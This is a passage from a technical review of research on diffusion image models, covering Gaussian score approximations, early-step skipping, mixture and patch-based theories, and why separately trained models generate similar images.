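| FFHQ-64 | 71 | 44.6 | 10% | 2.523 | +2.4% |
| FFHQ-64 | 67 | 32.7 | 15% | 2.561 | +3.9% |
| FFHQ-64 | 47 | 5.4 | 41% | 4.402 | +79% |

Both papers summarize this as a saving of 15–30% with less than a 3% increase in FID. That holds for CIFAR-10 and the animal faces. On human portraits, a 15% saving raised FID by almost 4%, and keeping the increase under 3% limited the saving to about 10%.

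The small improvements on the other two datasets could be chance, since each figure comes from a single set of 50,000 starting noises. If they are real, the reason might be that a Gaussian start suits FID, which compares Gaussian summaries of how an image-recognition network represents the two sets of images. Wang and Vastola suggested this in 2023. In 2024 they suggested instead that the diffusion network's early score might be a noisier version of the Gaussian one.

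On the portraits, FID rose with even the shortest jump, to σ = 60. This is puzzling because Wang and Vastola expect the Gaussian formula to work best on data without separate clusters, and they give this set of faces as an example. They conclude that the network may depart from the Gaussian in some interesting way on faces at high noise, but they do not identify how.

The table also shows that the path test was too lenient. On CIFAR-10, the paths stay close down to σ ≈ 1.92, but jumping to σ = 3.3 seriously damages image quality. On portraits, jumping to σ = 5.4 does too, although the paths don't separate until 4.37. An error concentrated in a few broad patterns barely affects an average over thousands of numbers, and later steps cannot correct it because those patterns have largely settled by then.

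Teleportation can also improve quality for a fixed number of network evaluations, by leaving more of them for the low-noise part of the path. With only five evaluations on CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver-v3, a fast sampler that uses statistics measured from the particular network, had a published FID of 12.21. Wang and Vastola reached 9.63 by jumping to σ = 20 first. With ten evaluations the gap was smaller, at 2.45 with the jump and 2.51 without. They chose these jumps from a grid of settings, which favours their method slightly. Portraits were again the exception. With DPM-Solver++, a related sampler, and 40 evaluations, a jump to σ = 20 raised FID from 2.46 to 2.65.

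### High resolution and text prompts

All these images are small by current standards. In another experiment, with an older sampler, Wang and Vastola could skip 40% of the steps on digits and CIFAR-10 without a visible change, but skipping more than 20% on 256 × 256 celebrity portraits produced visible distortions. They suspect that a poor estimate of the covariance caused the distortions. At that size the covariance table has nearly 39 billion entries, while an estimate from $N$ images can capture at most $N-1$ directions of variation.

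One way to reduce computation is to keep only the strongest patterns. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 10, 100 patterns explained the network's score as well as the full covariance did. But in *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?*, Karimian, Mohades and Lederer (2026) showed that dropping every pattern weaker than the noise can leave an error that remains however good the rest of the sampler is. They studied Gaussian data whose variances fall off as a power law, and replaced the weaker patterns with plain noise. The resulting error depends on the square root of the sum of the squared Wiener factors, $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, of the omitted patterns, so a hundred omitted patterns with a factor of 0.1 each count as much as one with a factor close to 1. This theorem is compatible with the CIFAR-10 result because it measures error by total variation, which includes any statistical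 difference between two distributions, even differences no viewer would notice.

For a text prompt, the formula would need the mean and covariance of all images that fit the prompt, but the training set may contain none. *Warm Starts Accelerate Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes one way around this. A small network uses the conditioning information to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the output. A separate diffusion model then starts from noise with those properties, which lets it skip many of the initial steps. This method replaces the measured statistics with learned ones and ignores how pixels vary together, which is the part of the Gaussian model that describes layout.

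### Faster methods since then

A saving of 15–30% makes sampling about 1.2 to 1.4 times faster. Current methods speed it up far more. FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model that makes pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels, normally takes 50 steps. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* reports that running it with 7 steps makes it 6.6 times faster but lowers its ImageReward, an automatic quality score, from 1.095 to 0.920. Developers can also distil a model, which means training a second network to reproduce the first one's results in fewer steps. A model that needs only a few steps has no long early phase to skip.

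The idea behind teleportation has lasted better than the method. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion* treats each spatial frequency as an independent Gaussian and calculates when its signal emerges from the noise. Until the high frequencies emerge, the network processes a small image, which takes much less computation. At the calculated times, the sampler enlarges the image and fills the new high frequencies with noise of the right strength. At 6.8 times the normal speed, this method scored 1.039 on ImageReward, well above the 0.920 of the plain 7-step version at almost the same speed. On a video model, it roughly doubled the speed with little loss on most quality measures.

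This method reduces the computation in the early network runs, whereas teleportation skips those runs entirely. It can handle prompts because the network still receives the prompt from the first step, and large images because the calculation needs only the average strength of each frequency, not a covariance between every pair of pixels.

*Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* uses the same order of frequencies to improve image quality. In samplers that add fresh noise at every step, it puts more of that noise into the frequencies that have not yet settled. This lowered one model's FID on 256 × 256 ImageNet images from 8.26 to 6.27 without retraining.

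### Proposals for training and other uses

Wang and Vastola also proposed changes to the networks and their training. A designer could add a linear bypass that computes the Gaussian denoiser directly, so the network only has to learn the remainder. Training could leave out the highest noise levels, since the formula already covers them. Rescaling the images so that all patterns have equal variance might speed up training, and they suggested that compressed representations such as Stable Diffusion's may be efficient partly because of a similar effect. They did not test these ideas.

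The endpoint estimate shows an image's likely layout well before sampling ends, so a Stable Diffusion user could in principle check it and stop early if the picture looks unpromising.

Wang and Vastola say that their findings helped inspire methods for fine-tuning image and video models. One is DenseDPO, which trains video models on human preferences. It adds noise of different strengths to a sample and denoises it again, producing variations at different levels of detail. People's choices between these variations give finer-grained information about what they prefer. Another approach concentrates fine-tuning on the noise levels at which the target features form.

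## 2024 to 2026: what networks learn beyond the Gaussian part

In their 2024 comparison, Wang and Vastola found that on all three datasets, the Gaussian formula no longer describes trained networks well at low noise, where edges and textures form. The training-set score describes them even worse, although it is the score that minimizes the training objective. The networks had learned something between a single Gaussian and the set of training images.

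### Mixtures of Gaussians

To see what lies between the two, Wang and Vastola returned to Gaussian mixtures. Instead of using the ten object classes, they sorted the training images into $K$ clusters of similar images, with means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_i$. The mixture's score is a weighted average of the clusters' Gaussian scores:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,(\Sigma_i+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mu_i-x)$$

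The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy image $x$ came from cluster $i$. The mixture's score is the Gaussian model's score when $K=1$, and the training-set score when each training image is its own cluster and so clusters have no variation within them.

At most noise levels above σ = 0.05, adding clusters brought the mixture closer to the network. The gain was negligible at high noise and rose to about one percentage point of explained variance at low noise. At the lowest noise levels, the fit improved up to about 100 clusters on CIFAR-10 and 200 to 500 on handwritten digits, then got worse.

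On CIFAR-10, the network's score most resembled one computed by grouping the images into a hundred clusters of about 500 similar images and pooling the statistics within each cluster. This is a sign of generalization, because if the network had memorized its training set, the fit would have kept improving until every image had its own cluster.

The figure of 100 is less certain than the general pattern. Wang and Vastola used a quick clustering method that they describe as not optimal. With 500 clusters, each covariance is also estimated from only about 100 images, so poor estimates could partly explain why the fit worsens. However, the training-set score also fits badly, even though it requires no covariance estimates.

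Mixtures with more clusters need fewer directions of variation in each. A mixture of 200 clusters with 384 directions each matched the network as well as one of 10 clusters with 1,024 each at σ = 0.1. Wang and Vastola picture the images as lying on a curved surface made of many nearly flat pieces.

Wang and Vastola examined the score on a plane through three handwritten 2s that the network had not seen in training. At σ ≈ 0.1, the network's score was nearly zero along the lines between the digits and inside the triangle they formed. Even the best Gaussian mixture did not reproduce this pattern. Sampling can stop where the score is zero, so the network may produce blends of digits as finished images. They suggest this as one possible mechanism of generalization.

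*Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure* (Li, Dai and Qu, 2024) finds that networks differ most from the Gaussian denoiser at intermediate noise. This is compatible with the Gaussian score failing at low noise. When an image has little noise, all competent denoisers return nearly the same image, but the score divides their differences by σ², which magnifies them. The Gaussian denoiser is the best possible linear denoiser, so a network can improve on it only by being nonlinear.

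### What networks learn first

Wang and Vastola also tracked the network's score during training, this time at points drawn from noisy images instead of pure noise. At σ = 10 and above, it steadily approached the scores given by all the formulas, which are nearly identical there. At σ = 1.5 and below, it first approached the Gaussian score and then moved slightly away. It kept getting closer to the training-set score but remained far from it. On handwritten digits, the network matched the single Gaussian first, then mixtures of two and five clusters.

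Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, solved the training process exactly for a linear denoiser, $D(x,\sigma)=W_\sigma x+b_\sigma$, with separate weights at each noise level. The squared error of such a denoiser depends on the training images only through their mean and covariance. If the mean is zero, the error in the weights for pattern $u_k$ shrinks with training time τ as

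$$e^{-2\eta\tau(\sigma^2+\lambda_k)}$$

where η is the learning rate. High-variance patterns produce larger inputs and therefore larger corrections, so the denoiser learns them faster.

The training time needed for generated images to have the right variance along $u_k$ is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda_k$, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. This is because the denoiser must be accurate down to a noise level of about $\sigma^2=\lambda_k$, where the rate in the exponent is proportional to $\lambda_k$. If training stops early, fine details are the least accurate part of the picture. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain malformed letter strokes and finger joints.

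They tested the law by measuring the variance of generated images along each pattern during training. The table gives the exponent α, where learning time is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. Where there are two values, the first is for patterns whose variance had to rise during training and the second is for those whose variance had to fall.

| Network and training data | α | Time for a tenth of the variance |
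|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | about 1 | about 10 times as long |
| Fully connected, 512-dimensional Gaussian data | 1.05 and 1.13 | 11 and 13 times |
| Fully connected, 32 × 32 portraits | 0.48 and 0.35 | 3 and 2.2 times |
| Convolutional U-Net, 32 × 32 portraits | about 0 | no longer |

The law works well for fully connected networks on Gaussian data and less well on photographs. It fails for the convolutional U-Net, the standard design for image diffusion, which applies small filters across the whole picture. In the U-Net, all the patterns whose variance had to rise did so together, and the early samples showed locally coherent patches instead of the outline of a face.

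Wang and Pehlevan attribute this to the small filters, which tie many spatial frequencies together so that the network cannot learn them separately. Width matters too. Networks with 4 channels per layer learned slowly and more nearly in order of variance, while those with 128 channels learned almost everything at once.

So a trained U-Net settles layout before detail when it generates an image, even though it learned both at about the same time. Wang and Vastola's finding that networks learn Gaussian structure first can still be true. Wang and Pehlevan found that a local linear filter approximates the U-Net well early in training, so the network can pass through a linear stage without learning the patterns one by one.

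Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, looked for a different order of learning, in which a network learns to remove heavy noise before light noise. They split the losses of U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10 by noise level and saw no meaningful pattern.

Marion and Wu also argue that we largely know why practical models do not memorize. Earlier experiments had shown that the number of training steps before memorization begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so training on large datasets ends long before that point, and networks never reach the training-set score. Marion and Wu consider what networks learn in the meantime a more pressing question.

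### Why separately trained models agree

Diffusion models trained on different images often turn the same starting noise into similar pictures. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) split 60,000 portraits from FFHQ into two non-overlapping sets of 30,000. On each set they trained a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer, which uses attention to combine information from all parts of an image. From the same noise, the four networks produced similar faces. These faces were closer to one another than to the nearest training images, so memorization cannot explain the resemblance.

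The two sets of portraits have almost the same mean and covariance, so the Gaussian formula gives nearly identical pictures for both, and these pictures resemble the networks' faces. Older image generators such as GANs do not show this agreement. Rotating a GAN's noise space does not change the set of images it produces, so the data do not determine which noise pattern should give which face. In a diffusion model they do, because the data determine the score, which sets the path from noise to image.

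Wang and colleagues found that faces closer to the Gaussian prediction also agreed more across the two sets. The correlation was only 0.244, so closeness to the prediction accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues sorted images along a chosen principal component and split them into two sets with different means or variances. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less. This is better evidence than the correlation, but it does not isolate the effect of the mean and covariance. For example, sorting portraits by background brightness could also change the poses and lighting in each set.

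The paper's main theoretical result concerns how a limited number of images affects a linear denoiser. On average, a denoiser fitted to $n$ images acts like one fitted to the whole population at a higher noise level. It treats the noise variance σ² as if it were κ, where

$$\kappa = \sigma^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}$$

The sum roughly counts the patterns that stand out above the noise. If the sum is 500, κ is 2σ² with 1,000 training images and less than 2% larger than σ² with 30,000. With few images, the denoiser shrinks weak patterns too far towards the mean, as if they were noise.

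Real networks behaved similarly. U-Nets trained on 1,000 or fewer 64 × 64 portraits mostly reproduced their training images, which a linear model cannot do. With 3,000 portraits they produced new faces, but these looked too much like the average face, with smooth textures and backgrounds. The generated images varied too little along the middle and weaker patterns. This deficit disappeared with about 30,000 portraits.

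The theory also predicts which starting noises lead to the most disagreement between models, using only the population covariance and the number of training images. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 portraits, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.33 over 1,000 starting noises. The actual disagreement was much larger than predicted, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the nonlinear part of the networks.

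### Building new images from local patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain that nonlinear part without assuming Gaussian data. They start from the training-set score and ask what prevents a convolutional network from learning it. They propose two constraints:

- **Locality:** the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around that pixel.
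- **Equivariance:** shifting the input image shifts the output by the same amount.

They then derive the denoiser that comes closest to the training-set score under both constraints. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of the same size in the training images, regardless of position. It then averages the centre pixels of those training patches, calculating the weights as the training-set denoiser does but from patches instead of whole images.

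Distant parts of a picture can now follow different training images, producing a mosaic. If the training set is one black image and one white image, the training-set score can only reproduce these two. The local version with 3 × 3 patches can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

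Kamb and Ganguli calibrated one quantity to the trained networks: the patch size, which shrinks as sampling proceeds. They then gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise. In their detailed results, the median $r^2$ between the two sets of finished pictures ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across two network designs and four datasets, including 0.90 for both designs on CIFAR-10. (Their abstract gives 0.95 for CIFAR-10.)

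The formula even reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

The match is weaker for networks with attention, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ for one such network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the training-set score. Where the formula produced a patchwork, the network often produced a recognizable object on a smoother background.

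In their 2025 post, Wang and Vastola acknowledge that locality-based models predict generated images better than their Gaussian theory. Matching patches can select one of two sharp alternatives, such as an edge in one position or the same edge two pixels to the left, which a Gaussian cannot do.

### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli derive locality from the design of convolutional networks. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues instead trace it to correlations between pixels in the images. They show that the best linear denoiser, which has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, is local in much the same way as trained networks.

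At high noise, only broad patterns remain visible, so the Wiener filter estimates each pixel by averaging over a wide area. This neighbourhood shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli's patches do, because each pixel's own value becomes nearly enough to estimate it.

Lukoianov and colleagues used this idea to build a denoiser that matched trained networks better than earlier models with hand-designed patches. For each output pixel, it uses the data covariance to get the Wiener filter's weights on the input pixels, and keeps the pixels whose weights exceed a threshold. It then compares only those pixels with the training images to compute the output pixel.

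The result is therefore consistent with Wang and Vastola's concession that the Gaussian formula predicts pictures less well than patch-based models do. The covariance used in the formula can still help determine which parts of an image a patch-based model uses. The improvement over earlier patch models comes from this combination, not from the Wiener filter used alone as a denoiser.

The evidence is mixed on whether locality comes from the data or the network. Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net could use the whole 32 × 32 image at every step, yet it relied on only a few pixels late in sampling, which suggests that locality comes from the data. But on the same celebrity portraits, the U-Net produced better-structured faces than a ResNet, a simpler convolutional network that could see at most 17 × 17 pixels at a time. Wang and Pehlevan's fully connected and convolutional networks also learned features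 of the same portraits in different orders. The covariance may set the approximate size of the neighbourhood, while the architecture affects how the network uses it.

The covariance also misses some long-range structure. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) uses the radius of the Wiener filter to estimate how large a patch a local denoiser needs. However, it notes that real images contain dependencies over longer distances than correlations between pairs of pixels show.

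Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, brought these patch-based models into one framework. In their framework, the models differ in which input pixels count in the comparison, which output pixels each comparison helps determine, and which images or patches it draws on. Earlier models either counted a pixel fully or ignored it. Niedoba and colleagues allowed partial weights and adjusted them to match a trained network. This reduced the error, especially at intermediate noise, where it had been largest. When they started from Lukoianov and colleagues' model, the adjusted weights came to resemble the smooth Wiener filter that this model thresholds.

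With these weights and additional training images, including mirror images, their model matched the networks' pictures more closely than earlier models did on CIFAR-10 and on 64 × 64 human and animal faces. But the adjustment uses the network's own outputs, so the better match is partly due to fitting, whereas the Gaussian formula uses only the training images.

### Behaviour and internal mechanism

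Wang and Vastola call their approach normative. It is difficult to learn how a large network works by examining it directly, so they first ask what the network would compute if it performed its training task optimally, then compare that with what it actually computes. The argument for this approach is that a simple formula can reveal structure in the network's behaviour, which people can use to speed up sampling or choose which noise levels to fine-tune.

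Without constraints, the optimal diffusion model only reproduces its training images, so each theory describes what is optimal under a chosen constraint. The Gaussian denoiser is optimal among linear denoisers, and Kamb and Ganguli's is optimal among those that are both local and equivariant. Only a comparison with trained networks can show whether a constraint was the right choice.

Even a perfect match between the formula's output and a network's would not show how the network computes its output. Researchers who trace circuits look for the units and connections that carry out a computation, and can test their account by altering those parts and observing what changes. Kamb and Ganguli explicitly contrast their derivation with such detailed study of trained networks, though they describe their formula as mechanistically interpretable. The formula specifies every step of its own calculation,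 but a network could produce the same output by other steps. For instance, Wang and colleagues' U-Nets and transformers have very different components but make similar faces from the same noise. The Gaussian theory accounts for the resemblance without identifying how either network computes a face.
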